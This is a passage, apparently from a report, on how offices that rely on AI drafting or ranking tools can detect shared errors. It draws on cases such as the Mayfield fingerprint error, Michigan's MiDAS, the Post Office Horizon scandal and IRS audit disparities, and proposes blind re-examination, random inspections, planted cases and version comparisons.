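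An office with more files would notice the drop sooner. The imagined office would go from about 17 faulty files a month to about 13, but chance alone can move a monthly total of that size by seven either way. Even after a full year, the fall from 200 to 160 would only just stand out. An office with 100,000 files a year would go from about 1,670 a month to 1,330. Chance seldom moves a total of that size by more than about 75, so the office could notice within the first month. The imagined office could notice nearly as soon if it charted struck-out files separately. It gets about four of these a month, and its examiners would go from reporting almost all of them as faulty to reporting fewer than one a month. But few offices would chart these files separately before they had a reason to suspect a problem with them.

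New rules, a change in which homes send in records, or a real improvement could also cause a visible drop, so the office should check the register to see whether the drop began on the day of an update.

Drift can also be gradual, and even a large office may then miss it. Suppose the tool never changes, but files with struck-out entries slowly grow from 1% to 5% of the total as more homes adopt the habit. The true share of faulty files rises from 16.6% to 20%. The share that examiners report rises only from 15.8% to 16.0%, so the system looks stable.

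## What earlier uniform errors show about detection

The care-home office is invented, but six real cases give some evidence of how institutions find out that most of their staff are making the same mistake. For each case, the useful questions are what common source produced the errors, who relied on it, which controls missed the errors, how long they lasted and what exposed them. Only the two most recent cases involved modern AI. The older ones are still worth studying because their errors got past second reviews, audits and appeals, which offices still use.

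### A fingerprint match that four examiners accepted

After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, the Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. An FBI computer searched for similar prints and listed 20 candidates from its criminal file. An examiner decided that the fourth candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and on 19 May a court-appointed expert also concluded that the print was his. All four were wrong, because the print belonged to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud.

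The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) traces the error first to an unusual resemblance. Ten features of the print fitted both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers. The breadth of the software's search also contributed. The FBI's databases held the prints of more than 47 million people but not Daoud's, so the search could return only lookalikes. If one person in ten million had a print this similar (an invented figure), a search of that size would find four or five on average.

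After finding ten matching features, the first examiner began to see others in the Madrid print that were really only in Mayfield's. The upper left part of the Madrid print didn't fit Mayfield's at all, which the examiners explained as a separate touch, perhaps by somebody else.

Several controls failed to flag the error. The verifier knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The unit head admitted that his high regard for the other two had biased his own review, which was not a complete examination. Another unit head's "peer review" then covered only the report's format and required contents. The first unit head also told the inspector general that he had not had to settle a single dispute between an examiner and a verifier since taking the job in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. That record could mean that the first examiners were careful, or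 that verification was a weak check.

Two other examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed dissimilarities. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had. The other thought he might have mentioned his concerns in passing. Their observations were probably the best warning available inside the laboratory, but no procedure recorded them.

It is less clear that anybody deferred. The inspector general found no sign that the verifier had rubber-stamped the match, though the verifier declined to be interviewed. The inspector general also gave weight to the court-appointed expert's agreement, since the expert had no colleagues at the FBI to offend. But the expert's task was to review the FBI's identification, so he presumably knew what the FBI had concluded, and Mayfield's lawyers chose him from three names that the FBI Laboratory had recommended. The print may also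 have been one that most examiners would misidentify whether or not they knew an earlier examiner's conclusion, like the hard cases on which unaided examiners make the same mistake.

The Spanish police compared the prints themselves, and the FBI learned on 13 April that their result was "negativo". Two days later, the FBI's examiners said they were "absolutely confident" in the match, without having asked the Spanish police for their reasons. They then sent somebody to Madrid to explain the match. The Spanish laboratory had three teams compare the prints again. According to Spanish officials, the teams found seven features that seemed to match Mayfield and several differences they couldn't explain. Emails from early May suggest that some Spanish examiners agreed with the FBI for a time.

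The FBI did not change its position until the Spanish police had named another man, Daoud. They had found documents with his name at the site of another explosion and had his fingerprints on file from an immigration violation. They told the FBI about Daoud on 19 May, the same day the court's expert endorsed the match to Mayfield. The FBI withdrew its identification of Mayfield on 24 May, about nine weeks after verifying it and almost six weeks after the first contrary result.

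Evidence from outside the laboratory had meanwhile made the error harder to correct. The FBI's field investigation found nothing that specifically linked Mayfield to the bombings, but found that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The unit head conceded that the laboratory might have revisited the identification with more scepticism if the man had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

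The Mayfield case is a weaker example of deference to a computer than it first appears. Some outside experts blamed excessive faith in the search software, but the inspector general rejected this explanation. Mayfield was only fourth on the list, and the same examiner had searched for at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. The experiment that altered examiners' candidate lists showed that a ranking can mislead them, but there is little sign that this happened here. The case also involved a single error, while a faulty drafting tool would repeat its error in many files. The comparison holds better for second review, which failed here even though all four people were experienced examiners.

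### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that could accuse a claimant of fraud, decide the case and start collecting money without any person taking part. It worked by fixed rules. If a claimant failed to return a questionnaire, for example, the system found fraud, according to a summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect. In an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

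Accounts of MiDAS often give its error rate as 93%. That figure comes from a partial review, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the findings that the computer made alone from those that also went to an investigator.

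| Who handled the case | Fraud findings | Share reversed on review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Almost 10,000 findings got past an investigator and were then reversed. The error rate was half as high when investigators were involved, but they may have received a different kind of case, since the agency doesn't describe assigning cases at random.

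*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, reports that the agency had made many of those findings after spreading a claimant's wages evenly over a quarter of the year. The agency had by then reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, and it had spread wages this way in 72% of the reversals. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

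Averaging accounts for about a third of the staff-reviewed cases in the interim count. The investigators may not have been deferring to the computer, because averaging was the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. A conscientious investigator who followed the practice would have reached the same finding, and so would a second reviewer. An office that looks only for blind trust in its software could miss a shared error of this kind.

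Not every reversal proves that the claimant was right. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. It also maintained that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The agency had an obvious interest in that interpretation, but even if it was correct, the fraud findings were wrong.

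Appeals gave a much clearer warning than staff review. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a trade-press summary of a state audit. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean 92% of all findings were wrong. But appeals resolved just 4,955 of these cases, or about 7% of the total. The same summary reports that many people couldn't appeal in time because the agency hadn't notified them properly. Those who did appeal joined a backlog that reached more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

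The system made fraud findings without human backup for 22 months, until 7 August 2015 (dates from Government Technology). According to the appeals ruling on FindLaw, the agency switched that feature off after problems arose. The Department of Labor and Michigan's auditor general identified faults in the rules and the notices only later. By then, a local television station had spent months reporting on people who were wrongly accused. The full review ended in August 2017, two years after the switch-off, and led the agency to refund more than $20.8 million.

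### Horizon and the missing money

From 1999 onwards, the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, which calculated how much money each branch should have. If there was less in the safe, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster who ran the branch liable, and in many cases it prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting. Unlike Michigan's claimants, who could blame a computer, subpostmasters often had no way to tell whether a shortfall came from the software or from their own till.

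Auditors, investigators and courts all relied on Horizon's figures. Auditors counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's total, investigators started from the difference, and courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. None of these steps tested the total, though each looked like a check on the one before. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge, and their pleas looked like independent confirmation that Horizon was right.

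Horizon had many different faults, which affected different branches at different times and by different amounts, unlike a tool that misreads every struck-out entry. This made the errors easier to mistake for separate thefts. Many subpostmasters later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. Someone who compared the shortfalls across all branches might have asked why so many subpostmasters had turned dishonest, but investigators worked one branch at a time.

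Subpostmasters exposed the problem by finding one another. *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009, and they formed a campaign group the same year. About 550 of them eventually sued, which gave their experts access to the supplier's records of known faults. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew.

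About twenty years passed between Horizon's introduction and the 2019 ruling. Horizon involved no AI, and the people it misled were reading an account balance rather than a drafted judgement. The closest parallel for an inspectorate is that each complaint arrived as a dispute about one person. A complaints team that closes cases one by one could also treat a tool's errors as separate disputes, unless it sorts complaints by the tool and version behind each finding.

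### A gap that no audited taxpayer could see

A subpostmaster knew that she hadn't taken the money, but a taxpayer who receives an audit letter can't tell whether people like him are audited more often than others. The IRS couldn't tell whether audit rates differed by race either, because tax returns don't record it.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and 780,000 audits. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, then estimated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. Weighting every return by that probability tends to understate the gap. Measuring how steeply audit rates rise with the probability tends to overstate it, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect things such as income. For about 2.5 million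 taxpayers in North Carolina, the researchers could check these tendencies against self-reported race from voter registration.

The two methods give an audit rate for Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate for everyone else. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for working people on low and middle incomes. A program based on rules and risk scores selected about three-quarters of the audited returns in this group, with no manual review at the selection stage, so these selections didn't depend on anyone deferring to the program.

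The gap didn't prove that the selection was flawed, because Black claimants might have underreported more tax. The IRS's ordinary audits couldn't settle the question, because they measure underreporting only on the returns the IRS chose to audit. But the IRS also audits a random sample each year to estimate how accurately people report their taxes. In 2014 this sample made up about 2% of audited returns. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these random audits from five years.

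Random and ordinary audits together show how likely the IRS was to pick people who underreported by a given amount. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group. Random audits find large errors in 10% of the group, and ordinary audits find them in 20% of the people picked. People with large errors are then twice as common among the audited as in the whole group, so their audit rate is twice 3%, or 6%. The researchers made this calculation separately for Black and other claimants at each level of underreporting.

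At every level, Black claimants had a higher estimated audit rate. The researchers estimated that if the IRS audited the same number of claimants but picked those who had underreported the most, the audit rate for Black claimants would fall from 3.00% to 0.74%, while the rate for others would rise from 1.04% to 1.63%. They attribute much of the actual gap to a policy choice about which kinds of underreporting to pursue.

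Researchers found the gap by combining ordinary audit records with estimates of race. The random audits only ruled out the most natural defence of it. The IRS had been collecting data from random audits for years, but no one had used it for this purpose. A 2019 analysis cited in the paper had already noted that the ten most heavily audited counties had mostly Black taxpayers. According to SIEPR's *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, the closer study became possible after President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity, and Treasury economists began working with Stanford researchers.

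The researchers found similar gaps in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, so the skew lasted at least eight years. In this case, unlike the others, any individual audit may have been justified. The error, if that is the right word, lay in the pattern of selection. The case is therefore a good comparison for a tool that ranks cases, but not for one that drafts findings.

### Two problems caught during trials

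The two modern AI cases are short, because both institutions found a problem before they had come to depend on the tool.

The UK Home Office piloted a language model that summarised asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript and were removed from the pilot. At that error rate, a service that summarised 10,000 interviews without checking for faulty summaries would have passed on about 900 of them.

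The comparison with the earlier cases is limited because a 9% fault rate doesn't show whether the faults shared a pattern or were scattered. A check like this also finds only what the checkers notice, and a summary that leaves out one important answer can look complete, so the pilot is no evidence that the remaining 91% were sound. It is good evidence that some faults are easy to catch when somebody examines the tool's output before officials rely on it.

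Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check, which scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in June 2025. The first version, trained on the city's past investigations, was more likely to flag migrants wrongly. The developers adjusted the training data, which removed most of the bias. The city then ran a live pilot in 2023, compared the people whom the model had wrongly flagged, and found a new bias against Dutch nationals and women. Smart Check was also no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and the city abandoned it.

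In this case, the control that missed the problem was the developers' own bias test. It was much better than the tests most offices run, but it found little bias in the adjusted model. The model then showed more bias on new applications. The city saw this only because it had decided in advance to compare groups and was willing to stop the project after years of work.

### What the six cases have in common

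| Case | Common source | Who relied on it | What stayed quiet | How long it lasted | What exposed it | AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayfield | A lookalike print, then a colleague's match | FBI examiners, perhaps the court's expert | Verification, report review | 9 weeks | Another country's police named another man | Search software only |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules, averaged wages | The agency and its investigators | Staff review | 22 months | Problems in operation, press reports, outside audits | No |
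| Horizon | Account balances | Investigators, prosecutors, courts | Branch audits, trials | About 20 years | Pooled complaints, the supplier's fault records | No |
| US tax audits | Automated selection | The IRS | Statistics without race | At least 8 years | Estimated race, then random audits | Risk scores |
| Home Office | Summaries by a language model | Officials in a pilot | Not known | Caught in the pilot | A check of the summaries | Yes |
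| Smart Check | A model trained on past cases | Caseworkers in a pilot | The developers' bias test | Caught in the pilot | A comparison of groups on new cases | Yes |

Exposing the four errors that lasted depended on information that the institution's usual checks hadn't used. For instance, the Spanish police had Daoud's fingerprints, and the Horizon claimants could compare their experiences. This fits the argument that controls fail when they compare a finding with something that contains the same error. The support is only modest, because other explanations could also fit so few cases.

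The table shows less about how quickly institutions respond. The FBI had a contrary result within four weeks and spent longer than that defending its match. Ten years passed between the first press reports about Horizon and the High Court's ruling. Michigan's judges were rejecting most of the fraud findings that reached them. In these three cases, someone outside the institution had good evidence well before the institution accepted that it had a general problem. An office that arranges an independent check therefore also needs to decide who must act, and how soon, when the check gives a different result.

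The two AI pilots ended well, but they don't show that AI errors are easier to catch. Both institutions published or shared their findings, and institutions with worse results may be less willing to do so. Neither tool was used long enough to produce the kind of long-running error seen in the older cases.

A more serious bias is that the table omits errors nobody has exposed. The cases can show what exposed some uniform errors, but not what share of such errors ever comes to light. They also overstate how often victims help expose errors. Mayfield, the benefit claimants and the subpostmasters all knew that an accusation was false and had a strong reason to fight it. A tool that wrongly clears care homes produces no such opponents, so errors of that kind are probably underrepresented. The durations are likely to understate how long uniform errors last, because an error that began alongside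 Horizon and is still running today has no end date to record.

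## Testing with evidence the tool has not touched

The FBI withdrew its match to Brandon Mayfield only because another country's police had a fingerprint that FBI examiners had never seen. An office that relies on an AI tool can produce its own independent evidence in five main ways.

| Test | Can find | Misses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind re-examination of closed cases | Wrong findings of any kind, including errors that every examiner makes with the tool | Errors that people also make without the tool | Examiners' time, and somebody to settle disagreements |
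| Random inspection of cases the tool did not flag | Violations that the tool ranks too low | Whatever inspectors overlook on site | Inspections that mostly find nothing |
| Known-answer cases | Whether examiners catch a particular kind of error | Errors nobody thought to plant | Preparing realistic cases |
| Random withholding of the tool | How the tool changes findings | Errors that people also make without the tool | Slower and less accurate work on the withheld cases |
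| Comparison before and after each version change | Errors that an update introduces | Errors in both versions | Little, if the office has kept old cases |

### Blind re-examination of closed cases

In a blind re-examination, somebody decides a case afresh without seeing the tool's output or the first finding. Take the office where aided findings are wrong 7% of the time and unaided examiners 15%, and assume that their errors are independent. If unaided examiners decide 400 randomly chosen closed cases again, the expected results are:

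| | Re-examiner right | Re-examiner wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original finding right | 316 | 56 |
| Original finding wrong | 24 | 4 |

The two findings disagree on about 80 cases, but the original is wrong in only 24 of them. A manager who counted every disagreement as an original error would put the error rate at 20%, nearly three times the true rate. Replacing the original findings with the new ones would raise the number of errors from 28 to 60.

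The adjudicator who settles the 80 disagreements should also be blind. The adjudicator should get the file and the two findings in random order, with nothing to show which came first or what the tool drafted. If an adjudicator who knew these things upheld half of the 24 wrong findings out of respect for the tool or the first examiner, the office would count only 12 errors. Mixing in some of the 320 cases on which both findings agreed also helps keep the adjudicator from assuming that every file is in dispute. About one in 80 of these agreed findings will be wrong too.

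If the adjudicator confirms all 24 errors, that is 6% of the sample. The re-examiners miss 15% of the original errors, so the office should divide the 6% by 0.85, which gives 7%. With a sample of this size, chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 4% to 10%.

This test also works better when the errors of unaided re-examiners are independent of those of aided examiners. If the two groups' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the test would find only 13 of the 28 errors. It would also produce only about 58 disagreements, which the office might take as good news. Re-examiners who learned the job with the tool may have learned to make the same errors, so the office should include some who learned without it.

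### How often unaided inspectors disagree

An office trying this for the first time may find more disagreements unrelated to the tool than it expected. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, reports a randomised trial among the food inspectors of Seattle and King County. Half of the staff spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and each scored the violations separately before they compared notes. Although they had seen the same conditions, they disagreed 60% of the time.

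The 60% is the share of inspections in which the two people cited major items of the health code differently, not an error rate (Ho and Elias 2019, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*). A single difference could be enough for an inspection to count. If there were 20 such items (an invented number), two inspectors who disagreed on 4.5% of them would differ somewhere in 60% of inspections. Some disagreements were about what the rules meant. In the *Boston Review*, Ho and Elias describe two inspectors who watched the same restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it.

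Across more than 28,000 solo inspections, inspectors in the trial's peer-review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the others, mainly because those who had been reluctant to cite violations began to do so. The group's inspectors also became more consistent with one another. But colleagues who discuss their cases can talk one another into the same mistake, so an office looking for shared errors should copy the first part of the method, in which each person records a finding before any discussion.

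Peer review on site takes a lot of time. If a pair gets through about as many visits as one person, each participant loses roughly a tenth of their working time by pairing up one day a week. The county kept the practice anyway, at monthly or bimonthly intervals. A field experiment with patents was less encouraging. Ho and Ouellette found in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* that peer review had substantially weaker results and higher costs than earlier writing had led them to expect. Re-examining files at a desk should take less effort than either, though 400 files at two hours each would still take 800 hours.

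The number of errors found also depends on who re-examines the cases. Ho cites a study of forty nuclear inspectors whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%. If someone at the bottom of that range re-examined all 400 cases, the office would find few errors and might conclude that there were few. It should divide the cases among several people and use cases with known answers to estimate what share of errors they miss.

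### Looking for clusters

Once the adjudicator has confirmed 24 errors, somebody should read those files and look for what they have in common. Suppose the tool's errors are all on files with struck-out entries, and such files make up 5% of this office's cases. The sample will contain about 20 of these files, and the adjudicator will confirm about 14 errors among them and 10 among the other 380. If the errors had fallen at random, only about one of the 24 would have involved a struck-out entry.

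A cluster like this points to a common source, which could be the tool, a vague rule, or files that are hard for everybody. The re-examiners' own mistakes help to distinguish these explanations. If they also go wrong on most struck-out files, the difficulty probably lies in the files or the rule. If they err on about three of the 20, as they do elsewhere, the tool is the likelier cause, and the office can check the saved drafts to see whether it gave the same wrong answer each time. Comparing 24 files on enough features will always turn up some coincidence, so the office should confirm a suspected pattern on a fresh sample of the same kind of file.

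A random sample is a poor test of rare cases. Suppose claimants with foreign documents make up 1% of cases and the tool is wrong on half of them. A sample of 400 cases would contain about four and reveal one or two errors, which nobody would notice among the rest. To find 100 such claimants by random sampling, the office would have to re-examine about 10,000 cases. If it instead draws 100 directly from the group, it should confirm about 37 errors. The office must then count the group as 1% of cases when it calculates its overall error rate, even though the group makes up about a fifth of the 500 files re-examined.

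This works only for groups that somebody has thought of. Good candidates include unusual document formats, languages other than the usual one, and any kind of file on which examiners often override the tool.

### Why a fresh decision is better than another check

Showing a reviewer the existing finding and asking whether it looks right would be quicker, but it may not work, however many reviewers the office asks. *JABER*, the preprint on quality control in data labelling, gives a mathematical reason why.

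In its model, a label is right or wrong, and a shared bias is active or not. An inspection asks one more person or AI model whether the existing label is correct. The chance that this reviewer supports the label depends on *w*, the strength of the real evidence, and *d*, the strength of the bias towards the existing label. On a log-odds scale, the two simply add up:

- label right, bias inactive: *w*
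- label wrong, bias active: −*w* + *d*

If *d* is exactly twice *w*, both expressions equal *w*, and inspections can't distinguish a right label from a wrong one that the bias protects. For instance, reviewers without the bias might support right labels 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. A bias of this strength raises support for the wrong labels it protects to 80% as well.

Suppose an office is initially 70% sure that a label is right and puts the chance of an active bias at 30%, independently of whether the label is right. Eight of ten reviewers then support the label. Before the reviews, the probability that the label was right and there was no bias was 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability that it was wrong and there was a bias was 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The reviews are equally likely under both explanations, so they don't change the ratio between them. The office should therefore be about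 85% sure (0.49 out of 0.58), rather than the 99.99% it would reach by ignoring the bias and treating the reviews as independent. A thousand more reviews in the same proportion would still leave it at about 85%.

An exact tie is unlikely, but a near tie is almost as bad. The information from each inspection shrinks with the square of the distance from a tie when that distance is small, so halving it means the office needs about four times as many inspections.

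A fresh label can break the tie if the strength of the bias, relative to the evidence, differs between deciding from scratch and checking an existing answer. An examiner who has never seen the draft should not be influenced by it, and would reach the same wrong label 20% of the time instead of 80%. But if the bias affects both tasks in the same proportion, fresh labels are no better than inspections. The proof also assumes that the bias stays constant and that we know how strong it could be, which an office will know only roughly.

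In an example from the preprint, AI models checked claims against evidence after reading a background note that dated the publication of *The Hobbit* to 22 September 1937, one day late. The initial label was correct, but the model that inspected it disagreed, and the model that produced a fresh label replaced it with the wrong one, because both had read the note. A third model, which had not seen the note and found its own evidence, restored the right answer. For an inspectorate, this means that a second decision based on the tool's summary of a file isn't independent of the tool, so the re-examiner has to open the original documents.

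Real data also show that a repeated check can reveal little. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, later AI judgements supported the initial choice 68.5% of the time when it was wrong and 68.8% when it was right. On another set, follow-up judgements helped identify wrong labels, but the replacement labels were wrong more often than the originals. In the 400-case example, too, unaided re-examiners are good at finding errors even though their own findings are worse on average. The experiments with real data used AI judges, so the percentages don't carry over to officials.

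### Random inspection of cases the tool did not flag

Re-examination works only for cases that somebody has examined. When a tool chooses which cases to inspect, the office has no findings on the rest, so it has to inspect some of them at random. The IRS's random tax audits serve this purpose.

In the earlier example, the tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 homes and overlooks 200 violations at small family-run homes. If inspectors visited 300 of the 9,000 unflagged homes at random, they would find about seven violations. This suggests about 210 among all the unflagged homes, though with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 80 to 430. The more useful finding would be that all seven were at small homes. If the office then visited 100 of the 500 small homes, it would find about 40 violations and could estimate that the whole group had between 150 and 250.

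The 300 random visits are hard to justify to a budget committee because the same number of inspections in the lower half of the flagged list would have confirmed about 60 violations instead of seven. Even if the random visits had found no violations, as many as 90 of the 9,000 unflagged homes could still have had one.

Inspectors shouldn't know which visits are random. An inspector who knows that the tool rated a home low-risk may look less carefully, and the test would then repeat the tool's mistake.

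### Known-answer cases and airport X-rays

Airport security has long used known-answer cases. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many planted items must retrain.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They measured reliability on a scale from 0, where differences between screeners' scores are entirely due to chance, to 1, where chance plays no part. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than one in ten. Scores also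 predicted which screeners would catch people carrying real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression but too low for decisions about somebody's job, for which Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If *k* times as many images are used, a reliability of *r* becomes

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

By this formula, which fitted the airport's data, reaching 0.9 would take about 390 images per screener. No inspectorate could plant that many files on each examiner, but it doesn't have to rank examiners to find an error they share. If ten examiners each judge ten planted files with struck-out entries, the office has 100 judgements showing how examiners as a group handle such entries.

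Planted cases also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% of them contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in trays but only 8% for images of bags. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes will score well without being any better at finding bombs. An inspectorate can partly avoid this problem by planting disguised versions of real closed files whose correct findings it has established.

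The X-ray machines in the study by Buser and colleagues had no automated explosive detection, so screeners had no suggestion to defer to. The study therefore supports using planted cases to measure vigilance, but not to test whether people catch a tool's errors. Maguire and Dunn have already evaluated planted cases with a baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically, in work for the US Federal Aviation Administration. To test deference, an inspectorate has to show the examiner a wrong draft along with the planted file.

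### Withholding the tool and comparing versions

An office that withholds the tool's drafts on a random share of files to measure deference can keep doing so as a permanent warning system. It can compare how often examiners find a fault with and without the draft, even if it doesn't know the right answers. In the imagined care-home office, examiners with the draft report about 16% of files as faulty, while examiners without it would report about 20%. Detecting this gap reliably takes about 800 withheld files, which is most of a year's work for that office but less than 1% of the files in an office with 100,000.

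The office should break the comparison down by type of file, because a tool that wrongly clears some homes and wrongly flags as many others would leave the overall rate unchanged.

Withholding a useful tool does some harm. If examiners make errors in 15% of files without the tool and 7% with it, withholding it from a hundred files leads to about eight more wrong findings, each affecting a home or claimant. A second unaided review of those files would prevent most of these errors, though it would require more work. But withholding the tool keeps examiners in practice. A limited search found no published example of an inspectorate that routinely withholds such a tool.

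Comparing versions takes the least work of the five tests. After an update, the office can run the old and new versions on last year's files. If they give different answers on 12 files out of a thousand, somebody needs to read only those 12. If the supplier may change the tool without notice, the office should repeat the run every month and compare the results with its saved outputs. The test will miss errors that both versions share and errors on kinds of case that last year's files didn't include.

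The old files also can't show how examiners will respond to the new version. To find out, the office can give the update to a randomly chosen half of its examiners first, then use its version records to compare the two halves. Comparing them over the same weeks keeps the office from mistaking a change in the rules or the cases for an effect of the update.

King County did something similar when it phased in restaurant ratings and hired independent contractors to observe kitchens without reporting to the owners. Inspectors began to cite fewer critical violations, but the contractors did not observe a matching improvement. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings themselves had made inspectors more lenient. No AI was involved, but comparing inspectors with one another could easily miss this kind of change.

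### The dissent deficit

If several examiners have judged the same cases, perhaps in a training exercise, the office can check whether they disagree less than they should. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie call such a shortfall a "dissent deficit". They count a panel as split if at least two members are on each side. If *K* members are each right with probability *p*, wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, and err independently, the chance of a split is

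1 − *q*<sup>*K*−1</sup>(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*<sup>*K*−1</sup>(*Kq* + *p*)

For ten examiners who are each wrong 7% of the time, this comes to 15%. In the office where examiners defer to the tool 80% of the time, ten of them would split on only about 6% of cases. The office can see this gap without knowing the right answer to any case in the exercise, but it needs an estimate of the examiners' accuracy from another source.

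Differences in case difficulty or examiner skill can produce the same gap even when no tool is involved. Suppose one file in ten is so hard that examiners get it wrong half the time, and they err on about 2% of the others. Their average error rate is still 7%, but the panel splits on about 12% of cases instead of 15%. If one examiner in a small panel is weak, that examiner may often be the lone dissenter, which doesn't count as a split. The preprint therefore recommends comparing cases of similar difficulty and using each member's own accuracy where possible.

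Finding no shortage of splits doesn't prove that advisers are independent either. In one of the preprint's examples, four advisers who are each right 70% of the time have positively correlated errors, yet they split two to two on 40% of questions, compared with 26% if they were independent.

The size of the deficit is harder still to interpret. In their preprint, Sasahara and colleagues suggest converting it into the number of independent members who would split as often as the group does. For the ten examiners above, that number is about six, whereas Kish's formula gave 1.9 for the same people. They have tested the measure only in simulations and warn that it needs calibration before anyone uses it to judge how strong the dependence is. An office could reasonably use a deficit as a reason to start blind re-examinations, but not as a substitute for them.

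### What to do after finding a shared error

The office should first stop using the tool on the kind of case it gets wrong, even before anyone knows the cause. Suspending it only for those cases creates much less extra work than suspending it entirely. If a file takes one hour with the tool and two without it (invented figures), the care-home office would need 50 extra hours a year to handle struck-out files by hand, and 1,000 to handle all files that way. If the office can't tell which cases are affected, it may have to suspend the tool entirely until it can. It should decide in advance who has the authority to suspend the tool and what result triggers a suspension, because the people who chose the tool will be tempted to explain the result away.

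The next step is to use the dependence register to identify the affected findings. If the care-home office has used the tool for three years, about 150 files contain struck-out entries, and about 120 of the findings are wrong. The search should start with the tool's output and the kind of file, not with the examiners who signed, since careful examiners will have signed some of the bad drafts too. Because a tool that misreads struck-out entries may also misread overwritten ones, the search should include a sample of 50 files with overwritten entries.

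Then the office has to reopen those findings, starting with any that put someone at risk now. A home the office wrongly cleared last month may still be giving residents the wrong doses, so it should come before a three-year-old file from a home that has since closed. Examiners should decide the reopened cases from the original records, without the old draft, and where the consequences are serious, two examiners should decide independently. The office should tell people it wrongly accused, even if their time to appeal has run out. It should also correct its archive, or the wrong findings will keep distorting accuracy checks and may be used to train the next tool.

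All of this requires people who can still do the work unaided. An office that cut its staff when the tool arrived may be unable to suspend the tool, reopen old cases and keep up with new ones at the same time. It may need to borrow examiners, delay routine work or retrain people who have never read a medication record without a draft from the tool. Regular blind re-examination and random withholding make this less likely because they keep some examiners working unaided.

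The office needs more than the supplier's assurance that the fault is fixed before it ends the suspension. It can run the corrected version on the 150 files, whose right answers it now knows, but a supplier that has seen those files may have corrected the tool only for them. A better test uses new struck-out files that the supplier hasn't seen and that already have unaided findings on record.

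## Choosing which differences to build in

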